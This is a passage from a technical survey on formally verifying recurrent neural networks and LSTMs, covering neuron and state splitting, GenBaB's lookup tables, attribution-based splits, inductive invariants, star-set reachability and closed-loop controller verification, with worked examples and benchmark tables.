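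The verifier has to recompute the later ranges to get this benefit. To bound a neuron at step k, CROWN passes back through about k copies of the cell, so after a split at step t the recomputation takes about (t + 1) + (t + 2) + … + T cell passes. For a sequence of 32 steps, that is 527 passes after a split at step 1, 392 after a split at step 16, and 32 after a split at step 31. Computing all the ranges at the root takes 528 passes, so a split at step 1 requires almost as much computation as starting again, and the verifier has to do it for both cases. It can skip this work by keeping the root's ranges for every neuron except the one it splits, but then it loses the main advantage of splitting early.

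On some networks the influence of early steps fades, so an early split isn't always better than a later one. If a neuron at step 1 has a coefficient near zero in the final bound, splitting it may gain little, however many steps follow. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio address a similar problem in feedforward ReLU networks by estimating each split's indirect effect on the relaxations of later neurons. They report speedups of one to two orders of magnitude.

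*Closing the Loop* compares early and late splits for neural networks that control a physical system. The system's state carries information from one time step to the next, much as a hidden state does. The paper's verifier, CLIPPER, can split the range of the state at any step and then recompute the later ranges separately for each part. In one experiment, CLIPPER split either the initial state alone or later states as well, stopping at 96 subproblems in both cases. Allowing later splits made the final over-approximation 1.4 times smaller on one benchmark and 1.7 times smaller on the other, but took 25% and 15% longer. The result suggests that always splitting at the first step is a poor rule, though these systems have only four and six state variables, so it may not carry over to a network with dozens of hidden units.

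### Where to cut a smooth function

Splitting the input range of a tanh or sigmoid neuron doesn't make the function linear on either part, so each split only reduces the relaxation error. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) presented VeriNet, an early verifier that splits such neurons, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*.

They also worked out which lines leave the smallest area between line and curve. For an upper line over [l, u], the best choice is the chord between the curve's end points if it stays above the curve. Otherwise, it is the tangent at the midpoint of [l, u] if that stays above the curve. If neither does, it is the tangent that passes through the curve's left end point. The lower line follows the mirror-image rule.

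We can use these lines to compare cuts by hand. The area between two straight lines over a range is the width of the range times the distance between the lines at its midpoint. For tanh on [−1, 3], this gives:

| Cut at | Area, left part | Area, right part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cut | – | – | 2.58 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| 1 (the middle) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The best cut is near 1.04 and is barely better than the midpoint. Cutting at zero is a poor choice because it leaves [0, 3] in one piece, and tanh bends sharply there before flattening out. Whether a range crosses zero therefore doesn't determine how loose its tanh relaxation is. The relaxation on [0, 3] has more than five times the area of the relaxation on [−1, 1], even though only the second range crosses zero.

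The middle of the interval isn't always a good place to cut either. Shi and colleagues give the example of a sine activation on [−2, 3], where the middle is 0.5 but the best cut is 1.52, close to the peak of the curve.

LSTMs also contain products. Suppose x has a range of width w₁ and y a range of width w₂. The best planes below and above xy enclose a volume of w₁²w₂²/2. If we cut the range of x so that a fraction θ lies on one side, the total volume is multiplied by

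$$\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2,$$

which is smallest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The best possible cut therefore halves the error of a product, while one cut removes the error of a ReLU completely. To reduce a product's error to a tenth by cutting one factor, the verifier needs ten parts.

### GenBaB: choosing the cut in advance

GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, is a branch-and-bound method for networks with almost any nonlinear function, and is now part of α,β-CROWN. It splits the ranges of the values that feed nonlinear functions. In an LSTM, the cell state c_t feeds both tanh(c_t) and the next step's product with the forget gate, so one split of its range tightens both relaxations. If GenBaB instead branched on each function separately, it would have to work out which other functions each split affected.

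To choose the branching point p for a function q on [l, u], GenBaB minimises the total gap between the upper and lower lines on the two parts:

$$P(q,l,u,p)=\int_l^p\bigl(\overline h_1(v)-\underline h_1(v)\bigr)\,dv+\int_p^u\bigl(\overline h_2(v)-\underline h_2(v)\bigr)\,dv.$$

Here h̲₁ and h̄₁ are the lower and upper lines on [l, p], and h̲₂ and h̄₂ are those on [p, u]. For a product, the integrals run over both inputs. If a value is an input to several functions, GenBaB sums their gaps.

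Solving this problem during the search would take too long, so GenBaB solves it beforehand for a grid of ranges between −5 and 5 and stores the answers in a lookup table. The grid spacing is 0.01 for functions of one input and 0.1 for functions of two. During verification, GenBaB uses the branching point stored for the nearest range, or the middle of the range if the table has no valid entry. An imprecise entry can slow the search but cannot make it unsound, because the two parts cover the whole range wherever GenBaB splits it.

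Each table takes 4 MB for a function of one input and 800 MB for a product, whose entries depend on four limits instead of two. Filling the tables took 55 seconds for a tanh network and 761 seconds for an LSTM, but they only need to be filled once per network.

### The shortcut score

GenBaB also needs a quick way to choose which value to split. During the initial bounding run, it has already found linear bounds on every candidate value v in terms of the network's input x:

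$$\underline A x+\underline c\;\le\; v\;\le\;\overline A x+\overline c.$$

GenBaB stores these bounds. To score a split, it recomputes only the relaxations of the functions that take v as input, which gives a bound of the form Av + c on the margin for each case. It then replaces v with its stored lower bound if A is positive, or its stored upper bound if A is negative, and minimises the result over the input region. This skips all the layers between v and the input. BaBSR simplifies its score further by dropping the term Av.

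In our example, we use the root relaxation, with b₁'s lower slope at 1/4, and carry every linear term back to the input. The estimated bounds are −0.15 for both cases of a₁, and −0.4 and −2.4 for the two cases of b₁. So a₁, the split that can prove the property, has the better shortcut score, whereas b₁ had the better BaBSR score.

Shi and colleagues tested the score and the table separately on feedforward CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a perturbation of 1/255 and a time limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images that CROWN could already certify or an attack could break, and kept up to 100 of the rest. The results below are for networks with four layers of 100 neurons (4×100).

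| Method | Sigmoid | tanh | Sine | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 28 | 25 | 4 | 44 |
| BaBSR's score, cut in the middle | 34 | 34 | 9 | 64 |
| Shortcut score, cut in the middle | 57 | 48 | 56 | 74 |
| Shortcut score, cut from the table | 58 | 49 | 60 | 82 |

For sigmoid and tanh, the choice of neuron matters far more than the branching point. Optimising the branching point added at most one verified image on any of the six sigmoid and tanh networks tested, as we might expect if the midpoint is usually close to the best place to split. It helped more with GELU, which bends mostly near zero, adding between three and eight verified images.

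Splitting helped much less on some other networks. On six of eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh, it certified more images, with the largest gain from 62 to 71 out of 100. It certified no more on the other two, where Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds were too loose. It helped more on a GELU residual network, raising the number of certified images from 24 to 74. On a benchmark of neural networks that plan the output of power plants, GenBaB proved 22 of 23 properties, compared with 16 without splitting, and an attack refuted the remaining one. The shortcut score helps little on ReLU networks. On one, it certified 46.0% of images, compared with 45.6% for BaBSR's score, and both reached 46.2% once the researchers added BaBSR's backup score.

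### Why LSTMs gain less than vision transformers

Shi and colleagues also tested GenBaB on LSTMs and vision transformers. A vision transformer, which isn't recurrent, cuts an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. It contains products, divisions and exponentials, and the ones tested also contain ReLUs. The MNIST LSTM comes from the PROVER experiments, with a perturbation of 0.01 and without filtering out easy images. The other networks classify CIFAR-10 images, filtered as before.

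| Network | No splitting | ReLU splits only | GenBaB | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
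| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

(A transformer's heads are parallel copies of the mechanism that combines patches.)

Almost all of the transformers' gain comes from splitting their ReLUs. Splitting the other functions as well adds only one or two images per network. Across the four transformers, that is 7 of the 65 images that ReLU splits left open and the attack could not break. On the LSTMs, GenBaB settles 11 of 191. GenBaB's extension beyond ReLU therefore helps transformers about as little as it helps LSTMs, and the transformers do better mainly because they contain ReLUs, which a single split makes exact.

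This can't be the whole explanation, because the feedforward sigmoid and tanh networks have no ReLUs either, and splitting roughly doubled their counts. One difference is that an LSTM multiplies its gates, and a split only halves the error of a product. GenBaB may also be missing the main benefit of an early split. It enforces each split with a multiplier, as *Beta-CROWN* does, but keeps the root's ranges for all other neurons, so the later gates in an LSTM keep relaxations that are wider than they need to be after the split. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether recomputing those ranges would help. A simple test would be to recompute the later ranges once in the subproblems left open at the time limit and measure how much the bounds improve.

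For the MNIST LSTM, better bounding gained far more than splitting. PROVER certified 63 images, and α,β-CROWN certified 82 before any split. Unlike PROVER, α,β-CROWN bounds the sigmoid and tanh separately, then bounds their product xy with a blend of two planes:

$$xy\;\ge\;\alpha\,(y_lx+x_ly-x_ly_l)+(1-\alpha)(y_ux+x_uy-x_uy_u),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

where x_l, x_u, y_l and y_u are the limits of x and y. Both planes leave the same volume below the surface, so volume alone cannot decide between them. α,β-CROWN chooses α by gradient ascent on the final bound.

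### Choosing hidden states by attribution

Lin and Hong choose the time step and neuron together. Their method starts from POPQORN's bounds and splits only if these fail. It then scores hidden neurons with a gradient-based version of SHAP, a general technique for attributing a model's output to the quantities that produced it. For each neuron, this estimates how much its value contributes to the correct class's score, compared with its values on randomly perturbed inputs.

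Among neurons whose ranges cross zero, the method selects the five with the largest absolute scores. It sorts these by time step and splits the earliest. It then recomputes the ranges at all later steps, separately for each case, and checks whether both cases are proved. If not, it moves on to the next candidate whose range still crosses zero. Working forward in time can reduce the number of splits, because an early split sometimes makes a later candidate stable. The limit is 31 splits, the number in a complete tree on five neurons.

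The SHAP score measures how much a neuron affects one class's score, not how loose its relaxation is, so a neuron that strongly affects the output but barely crosses zero can outrank one with a much larger relaxation error. The SHAP score also ignores the rival class, although the margin depends on both classes. In our example, it correctly selects a₁. With F as the class score, and comparing the clean input with inputs drawn uniformly from the region, the absolute SHAP scores are 0.25 for a₁ and 0.125 for b₁.

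Lin and Hong tested plain recurrent networks on CIFAR-10 images cut into sequences and on MNIST pen strokes, using the first 50 samples of each dataset. They allowed an l₂ perturbation of radius ε at every time step. For each sample, they raised ε from 0.005 towards 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed, then tried splitting at that radius. They counted a sample as recovered if splitting produced a proof. The table shows the number recovered at widths of 16, 32 and 64 hidden units. All 50 samples needed splitting in most settings, and at least 43 did in the rest.

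| Task | Time steps | ReLU: 16, 32, 64 units | tanh: 16, 32, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 24, 33, 32 | 35, 28, 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 16, 20, 26 | 34, 27, 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 16, 19, 12 | 21, 13, 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 18, 17, 12 | 16, 10, 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20, 24, 10 | 30, 19, 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 15, 17, 6 | 21, 11, 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 13, 17, 7 | 22, 2, 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5, 11, 3 | 16, 9, 6 |

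The method usually recovers fewer samples as sequences get longer, which Lin and Hong attribute to the fixed budget of splits. Five candidates are about 4% of the hidden neurons in a network with 8 steps and 16 units, but only about 0.2% with 32 steps and 64 units. The method also recovers fewer samples in wider networks, especially with tanh. On pen strokes with 128 units, it recovered at most 6 of 50 samples, and with tanh it recovered none at 35 or 40 steps.

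Tanh usually does better than ReLU in the narrowest networks, but ReLU tends to do better as width grows. Lin and Hong attribute this to tightening a few influential tanh neurons being enough in a small network, while making the chosen neurons exact helps more in a large one. The way they split tanh may also contribute. In these experiments they cut its input range at zero, and because neither part then crosses zero, the method can't split the neuron again. For example, a tanh neuron with input range [−1, 3] would keep its loose bounds on [0, 3] for the rest of the search.

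For any sample that passed at least one radius, POPQORN had already proved robustness at a radius only 0.001 smaller than the one where it failed. Its exact limit lies somewhere between the two, so the gain from splitting may be even less than 0.001. Lin and Hong don't continue the sweep after a recovery, so these counts measure how often splitting helps a nearly successful proof, but not how far it can raise the certified radius.

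They also test splitting only against no splitting. Without a run that picks neurons at random, or by a score such as BaBSR's, we can't tell how much the attributions contribute. Some of the recovered samples might not need splitting, since optimising the slopes of POPQORN's lines could also improve the bounds. Splitting took longer than POPQORN alone in every setting, and the increase was larger for tanh than for ReLU. SHAP scoring takes longer on longer sequences, but it runs only once per sample, and most of the extra time goes to bounding the new cases.

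### Recoveries on LSTMs

For small MNIST LSTMs, Lin and Hong replaced the split at zero with one that minimises the total relaxation area, using the same formula as GenBaB. Each entry below is the number of samples recovered out of those that needed splitting.

| Time steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
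| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong report that the number of recoveries rises up to 2 time steps and then falls. It rises partly because more samples need splitting at 2 steps than at 1. With 16 or 32 units, the share recovered falls from the start, from more than 80% at 1 step to 16% at 7. Lin and Hong explain that each additional step adds four gate relaxations, so one split removes a smaller part of the total error.

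At 7 steps, Lin and Hong's 15 recoveries out of 50 are not directly comparable to GenBaB's two extra images out of 100. Lin and Hong test each sample at the first radius where its proof fails, so every sample is nearly provable by design. GenBaB uses the same radius for every image, so an image that remains unverified may be far from provable. GenBaB also starts from tighter bounds, which leave fewer easy cases for splitting to settle.

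### A smaller area does not guarantee a better bound

Lin and Hong claim that their optimised cut "never loosens the abstraction". They argue that the candidate cuts include the two ends of the range, which correspond to not splitting, so the best cut cannot have a larger area than the original relaxation. This is correct for the area, but the verifier needs a higher lower bound on the margin, which a smaller area does not guarantee.

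For a ReLU, the area-minimising cut is zero, so we can test the claim on our example. Lin and Hong use parallel lines for an unstable ReLU, which gives b₁ a lower slope of 1/4, and the root bound is −0.15. Their method would split a₁, the neuron with the larger SHAP score. The area between a₁'s lines falls from 1 to 0 in both cases. But the published procedure recomputes ranges only for *later* steps, and b₁ is at the same step as a₁. It therefore keeps its old range and its slope of 1/4. In the active case,

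$$F\ge 0.6-s+\tfrac14(2s-1)=0.35-\tfrac12s,$$

which is −0.15 at s = 1. In the inactive case, the bound is 0.35 + s/2, which is −0.15 at s = −1. The split has removed all of a₁'s relaxation error without improving the bound in either case.

Splitting b₁ makes the bound worse, although the area between its lines falls from 3 to 0. The formulas in the paper have no multipliers to enforce the split, so they give the same −0.4 and −2.4 as before, when we ignored the constraint on b₁. Even splitting both neurons would not prove the property:

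| Case | Lower bound on F |
|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ both inactive | 0.6 |
| a₁ active, b₁ inactive | −0.4 |
| a₁ and b₁ both active | −1.4 |
| a₁ inactive, b₁ active (impossible) | −2.4 |

(These figures keep the root's finding that a₂ is always active.)

The proofs Lin and Hong report are still valid, because their bounds are sound, though sometimes looser than they need to be. The example has just one step after the split, and the only neuron that matters there is already stable. In a longer network, recomputing the later ranges can help, and probably accounts for many of the recoveries.

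Shi and colleagues also note that the planes with the smallest possible gap for one product need not give the best bound for the whole network, which is why they optimise the blend. Lin and colleagues chose DeepPrism's weights for volume and tilt by the average margin they produced. The best weight for volume was 0.674, but it would have been 1 if volume alone were the right measure.

A verifier can prevent a split from lowering its bound by keeping the higher of the parent's bound and the newly computed one, since the parent's lower bound remains valid in every subproblem. To make progress, it also has to adjust the other relaxations to the split. If it reoptimises b₁'s lower slope in each case of a₁, it gets the earlier bounds of 0.1 and 0.6, which prove the property without changing b₁'s range.

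## Long sequences, unbounded time and control loops

Bounding and splitting an unrolled network both work less well as the sequence gets longer. Some properties must also hold for an unlimited number of steps. For example, a controller that balances a pole should keep it balanced for as long as it runs. In these cases we can look for a bound on the hidden state that holds at every step, or pass sets of hidden states from one step to the next.

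### What unrolling costs

How much unrolling enlarges a network depends on the property. A property of only the final output requires extra copies of the recurrent layers but just one copy of the layers after them, while a property that limits the output at every step requires copying the whole network. The speaker-recognition networks that Jacoby and colleagues tested have about 220 neurons. If such a network has a single recurrent layer of 8 units, unrolling it over 20 time steps adds 152 neurons in the first case and about 4,200 in the second.

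Akintunde and colleagues published RNSVerify, the first verifier to unroll recurrent networks, in 2019. It encodes the unrolled network as a mixed-integer program. A feedforward network takes all its inputs at the first layer, but a recurrent network reads x_t only at step t, so RNSVerify has two ways of feeding in the sequence. "Input on start" puts the whole sequence into the first layer and adds neurons that carry each later input forward to the step that reads it. "Input on demand" connects each input directly to the copy of the cell that reads it. Both give the same outputs, but input on start needs more neurons because the input for step t has to be carried past t − 1 copies of the cell. Over 20 steps, inputs have to be carried past a copy of the cell 190 times, and each time requires extra neurons.

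Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, timed RNSVerify and two later methods on a policy that steers a simulated lunar lander and has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property limits the lander's angle at one chosen time step. The times below are in seconds, and each entry covers three different limits.

| Time step | RNSVerify | Direct encoding | Direct encoding, bounds first |
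|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 7 | over 10,000 | 148–186 | 99–108 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Hosseini and Lomuscio's direct encoding, introduced in 2023, writes the recurrent cell's constraints into the mixed-integer program step by step, without first building a feedforward network. The newest method also runs bound propagation beforehand, so the solver needs no binary variables for stable ReLUs. The paper describes the gain as about an order of magnitude, but at ten steps it is closer to a factor of four. Better encodings allow more steps, but verification time still rises steeply with each added step.

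### Invariants

An invariant is a bound on the hidden state that holds at the start and, if it holds before a step, also holds after it. By induction, it holds at every step. Jacoby and colleagues built a verifier, RnnVerify, on this idea and illustrate it with their one-unit network h_t = ReLU(x_t + h_{t−1}). Suppose every input lies between −3 and 3, and we want to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

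Let m be the value stored before step t, so m is 0 at step 1. We guess that m ≤ 3(t − 1). To check the guess, we take a single copy of the cell and treat both m and the time t as ordinary inputs. The proof then has three parts:

1. At t = 1 the bound requires m ≤ 0, which is true.
2. If m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x ≤ 3, the new value ReLU(x + m) is at most 3t. This is the same bound one step later, so the guess is an invariant.
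3. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, which is 15 or less for the first five steps.

Parts 2 and 3 are each one query to a feedforward verifier. The network in these queries is only one neuron larger than the original, however many steps the property covers.

RnnVerify can use a binary search to find the slope (3 in this example). If the query in part 2 fails, the bound is too tight and the slope goes up. If part 2 succeeds but part 3 fails, the bound is too loose and the slope goes down. With several units in a layer, the search is harder because each unit's bound depends on the others. In a two-unit example, the first unit can have a slope of 8 if the second has a slope of 0. Raising the second slope to 2 changes the first unit's limit to 3 + 8(t − 1) + 2(t − 1), which exceeds 8t from the fourth step on. (Jacoby and colleagues print this example with three steps, for which a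 slope of 8 still works.) RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer program to choose all the slopes together.

The query in part 2 is an ordinary verification problem, so it may itself need branch and bound. Hosseini and colleagues use a small network that reads two inputs between 0 and 1 and updates its state by

$$z_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(z_{t-1}+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)\bigr),\qquad z_0=0.$$

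The state is always 0, but with interval arithmetic its upper bound rises by 1 at every step. To prove the invariant z ≤ 0, we must show that ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) is never positive. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5, which is too loose to prove this. If we split the neuron, the expression becomes −2x₁ in the active case and −(x₁ + x₂) in the inactive case, and neither can be positive. One split in a one-step network therefore proves the invariant for sequences of any length. In the unrolled network, every time step would have its own copy of that neuron to split.

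### Why a failed invariant proves nothing

Suppose we halve the weight on the stored value, so that h_t = ReLU(x_t + ½h_{t−1}), again with inputs between −3 and 3. If every input is 3, the output approaches 6 but never reaches it. We want to prove that the output stays below 10.

A bound of the form m ≤ α(t − 1) needs a slope of at least 3, because the first step can take the stored value from 0 to 3. With a slope of 3, the bound is a valid invariant and limits the output at step t to 1.5t + 1.5. This proves the property for five steps. At the sixth step the limit is 10.5, and the verifier returns an apparent counterexample, such as t = 6, m = 15 and x = 3. No input sequence can reach this state, because the stored value is at most 5.81 after five steps.

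A failure in part 2 is just as inconclusive. The bound h ≤ 5.9 is true for the first five steps, but the query covers every stored value up to 5.9, and from 5.9 the next value can be 5.95. The bound is therefore not inductive, meaning that its holding at one step doesn't guarantee that it holds at the next. A constant bound of 6 is inductive because 3 + ½·6 = 6, and it proves the property for any number of steps.

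Jacoby and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested RnnVerify on 2,850 queries about six speaker-recognition networks, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps and perturbations of up to 0.01. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the queries, with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and could not decide the other 931. It generally proved fewer queries on longer sequences, because the linear bounds keep growing while the neurons' values mostly do not. On a smaller network, it proved a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, whereas RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

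These tests used the same clean input at every time step. This suits the basic method, which applies the same input limits throughout. If the clean input changes over time, those limits have to cover all of its values, and the region may become much larger than the perturbation we care about.

### Properties with no last step

A bound that grows with time cannot guarantee that an output stays below a fixed limit forever. Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 method also used invariants to prove that an agent stays safe for unlimited time, and Hosseini and colleagues extended this to linear temporal logic, which combines conditions on the present state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In their setting, one or more agents with recurrent networks act in an environment that may respond in several ways. If everything is piecewise linear and the property covers a fixed number of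 steps, a mixed-integer program can settle it. They prove that the problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can settle every such property.

For "always" properties, two searches run side by side. One starts from the initial states and collects every state the system can reach, until another step adds no new ones. The other starts from every possible state, reachable or not, and computes where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on, until all the remaining states satisfy the property.

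In the network with the halved weight, the first search never ends, because the upper limit keeps rising towards 6 (3, 4.5, 5.25, ...). For the second search, suppose we know only that the stored value starts between 0 and 100. The upper limit then falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.88 and 8.94. After five steps the output is below 10 from any starting value in that range, and a direct check covers the first five steps, so the output never reaches 10.

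To refute an "eventually" property, the algorithm looks for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state without having satisfied the property and so can repeat forever. As printed, it checks only whether the set of states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step, which isn't enough. Suppose a counter starts anywhere between 0 and 10 and falls by 1 each step. The first two sets, [0, 10] and [−1, 9], overlap, but no path returns to an earlier value, and every path eventually drops below −5. A correct check must find a single path that visits the same state twice. A mixed-integer program can do this by setting the variables of the two steps equal.

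Hosseini and colleagues proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. A policy with one layer of 32 units was harder to verify. The run took 41 seconds for one limit on the pole's angle, took 7,571 seconds for another, and exceeded 10,000 seconds for the other two. These results apply to piecewise-linear approximations of the physics, not to the original equations.

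### Star sets

Set propagation computes the set of hidden states the network can reach at each step and checks the resulting outputs against the property. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, represent these sets as stars. A star has a centre c, directions v_i, and coefficients α_i that satisfy linear constraints:

$$\Bigl\{\,c+\sum_i\alpha_iv_i\;:\;C\alpha\le d\,\Bigr\}.$$

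A star can represent any bounded region with flat sides exactly. A weighted sum changes only the star's centre and directions. At each time step, the method multiplies the stars for the previous hidden state and the new input by their weights, then adds them. The sum is exact as long as the inputs at different steps vary independently, as they do in an all-step perturbation.

If the input to some ReLU can be either positive or negative over a star, the exact method splits the star in two at zero, adding one constraint to each part. The exact reachable set is the union of all the resulting stars. Branch and bound splits neurons in the same way, but it discards a case once it has proved the property there, while exact set propagation has to keep it.

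A network with n hidden units and p output units can produce up to 2^(Tn+p) stars after T steps, but the actual number varies greatly between inputs. Tran and colleagues tested 25 inputs on a small speaker-recognition network, and ten of them needed only one star even at 20 steps. For another input, there were 3 stars at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, while the time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. The number of stars grew about 1.6 times per step, and at that rate it would reach some 63 million at 40 steps. On average, the exact method was about 10 times faster than RNSVerify at 20 steps.

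Tran and colleagues describe their method as avoiding unrolling. It doesn't build an unrolled network, but each star keeps separate coefficients for the inputs at every step so far. With 40 inputs per step, a star has 800 coefficients by step 20.

Tran and colleagues also found that the small network was not robust for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps, although RnnVerify had proved it robust for all 25. The results may disagree because the two papers test different properties. Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the class with the second-highest score could overtake the correct one, while Tran and colleagues checked whether any class could. RNSVerify is complete, and its results had matched RnnVerify's on the narrower property, which supports this explanation. It is harder to explain why RnnVerify still proved the network robust for all 25 inputs when Tran and colleagues raised the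 perturbation limit from 0.01 to 1.

The approximate version relaxes each unstable ReLU with a triangle, so it needs only one star per step. It can compute the neurons' ranges with linear programs or estimate them quickly from the limits on the coefficients. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs each method verified at 20 steps and the average times.

| Recurrent units per layer | RnnVerify | Stars, linear programs | Stars, quick estimates |
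|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25, 5.0 s | 23, 0.08 s | 23, 0.05 s |
| 2 and 2 | 25, 8.3 s | 9, 91.7 s | 6, 0.28 s |
| 4 | 12, 150.8 s | 25, 0.13 s | 24, 0.05 s |
| 4 and 2 | 15, 14.1 s | 18, 14.3 s | 15, 0.33 s |
| 4 and 4 | 8, 2.6 s | 21, 509.0 s | 12, 0.43 s |
| 8 | 2, 14.4 s | 17, 10.6 s | 9, 0.07 s |

The comparison favours RnnVerify because it had an easier property to prove. Even so, stars with linear programs proved more inputs than RnnVerify on all four of the larger networks. But they were much slower on the network with two layers of 4 units, where the quick estimates proved fewer inputs than the linear programs but more than RnnVerify.

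### How a control loop changes the problem

A classifier's inputs come from outside, and an adversary can perturb each one separately. In a control loop, the network's output acts on a physical system (the plant), and the plant's new state becomes the next input. Only the initial state and any disturbances can vary independently. The verifier therefore has fewer quantities to split, but each input depends on all earlier steps.

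A verifier that ignores these links can compute bounds that widen from the first step, even when the system is stable. Suppose the controller applies u = −½ReLU(x) and the next state is x + u. If x starts between 0 and 1, it halves at every step, so its true range is [0, 0.5] after one step and [0, 0.25] after two. If we bound x and u separately, we get [−0.5, 1] after one step and [−1, 1] after two.

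With a recurrent controller, the current input and the stored hidden state both depend on the same initial state. Adding their sets as if they were independent, as the star method does for separate inputs, would no longer be exact. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep the dependence by describing both sets with the same variables. They use hybrid zonotopes, sets of the form

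$$\{\,G_c\xi_c+G_b\xi_b+c\;:\;A_c\xi_c+A_b\xi_b=b\,\},$$

where each entry of ξ_c lies between −1 and 1 and each entry of ξ_b is either −1 or 1. The continuous variables ξ_c describe a region with flat sides, and the binary variables ξ_b choose between such regions. Each unstable ReLU adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations. A single hybrid zonotope can therefore represent exactly what might take 2ᴺ stars for N unstable ReLUs, and its size grows only in proportion to N. The exponential cost returns when we check whether the set contains an unsafe state. That check is a mixed-integer program, and the solver has to branch on the binary variables.

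To limit this cost, Zhang and Xu can cap the number of binary variables, treating the ReLUs with the largest triangles exactly and relaxing the others. The same sets can also be used to compute backward from an unsafe region to the initial states that lead into it.

In Zhang and Xu's main test, two carts are joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 units approximates the carts' motion, and another with 8 units approximates the controller. Only 9 ReLUs were unstable over a horizon of five steps, so the exact computation was easy. Zhang and Xu report no running times, and their guarantees apply to the network that approximates the carts' motion, not to the carts themselves.

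### Branch and bound for feedback systems

CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop* (September 2026), applies branch and bound to the whole control loop. It bounds the plant's nonlinear equations above and below by linear functions, so it can propagate linear bounds through the plant and controller together across all time steps. Besides the state splits described earlier, it can split neurons in the controller, and it uses the gradient of the bound to estimate which split would help most.

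CLIPPER was tested only on feedforward controllers, so the results are not direct evidence about recurrent ones. The tests cover 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. Eight of the 12 properties are true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. It failed on the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking problem with 4. For the four false properties, the paper reports only how long each tool took to compute the reachable set, and CLIPPER computed it for all four.

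The closest competitor, CORA, handled eight of the 12 problems and was faster than CLIPPER on three of them. It needed 7.4 seconds for one robot-navigation problem that took CLIPPER 105.5, probably because CLIPPER reports the states at each step as a box, which fits poorly when the set of states rotates as the robot turns. CLIPPER was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than two older tools that encode the whole loop as a mixed-integer program, on the problems those tools could handle.

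CLIPPER never split a neuron in these 12 problems. Its estimates always favoured splitting a state variable, because most of the looseness came from the plant's equations. One controller had 500 neurons, but only 7 were unstable in the first bounding run. The experiments therefore test state splitting but not the combination of state and neuron splitting.

Unrolling reaches its limit much sooner with camera-based controllers, which are larger. *Closing the Loop* describes an earlier study that could unroll an emergency-braking system for at most three control steps. In that study, 3,868 of 10,000 small regions of distance and speed were neither proved safe nor shown to fail.

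A recurrent controller would also pass its hidden state from one step to the next. Linear bounds can follow these extra links, but when CLIPPER splits a state and restarts from the smaller range, it would also need a range for every hidden unit. With 4 state variables and 64 hidden units, these ranges would form a 68-dimensional box. Splitting states alone would probably not be enough, and the choice of whether to split hidden states or neurons would matter much more than it did here.

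### Choosing a method

For a short sequence of known length, unrolling the network and splitting it is a sensible first approach. It can return a counterexample and also works for LSTMs. Whether it is feasible depends mainly on how many neurons are still unstable after the first bounding run, so they are worth counting before giving up on a large network.

If the computed ranges keep widening while the hidden states in test runs stay within a narrow band, an invariant is more promising. To find a candidate, we can record each unit's range over many test sequences, enlarge the ranges slightly and check whether one step preserves them. If a unit can leave its range, we widen that range and try again. Constant bounds are worth trying before bounds that grow with time. Even an invariant too weak to prove the property can tighten the intermediate bounds at every step of the unrolled network.

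Exact set propagation suits small ReLU networks, particularly when we want all the counterexamples. We can run it for five or ten steps, measure how fast the number of sets grows, and estimate whether running it on the full sequence is feasible. If the number grows too fast, the approximate version may still prove the property, but it can't refute it.

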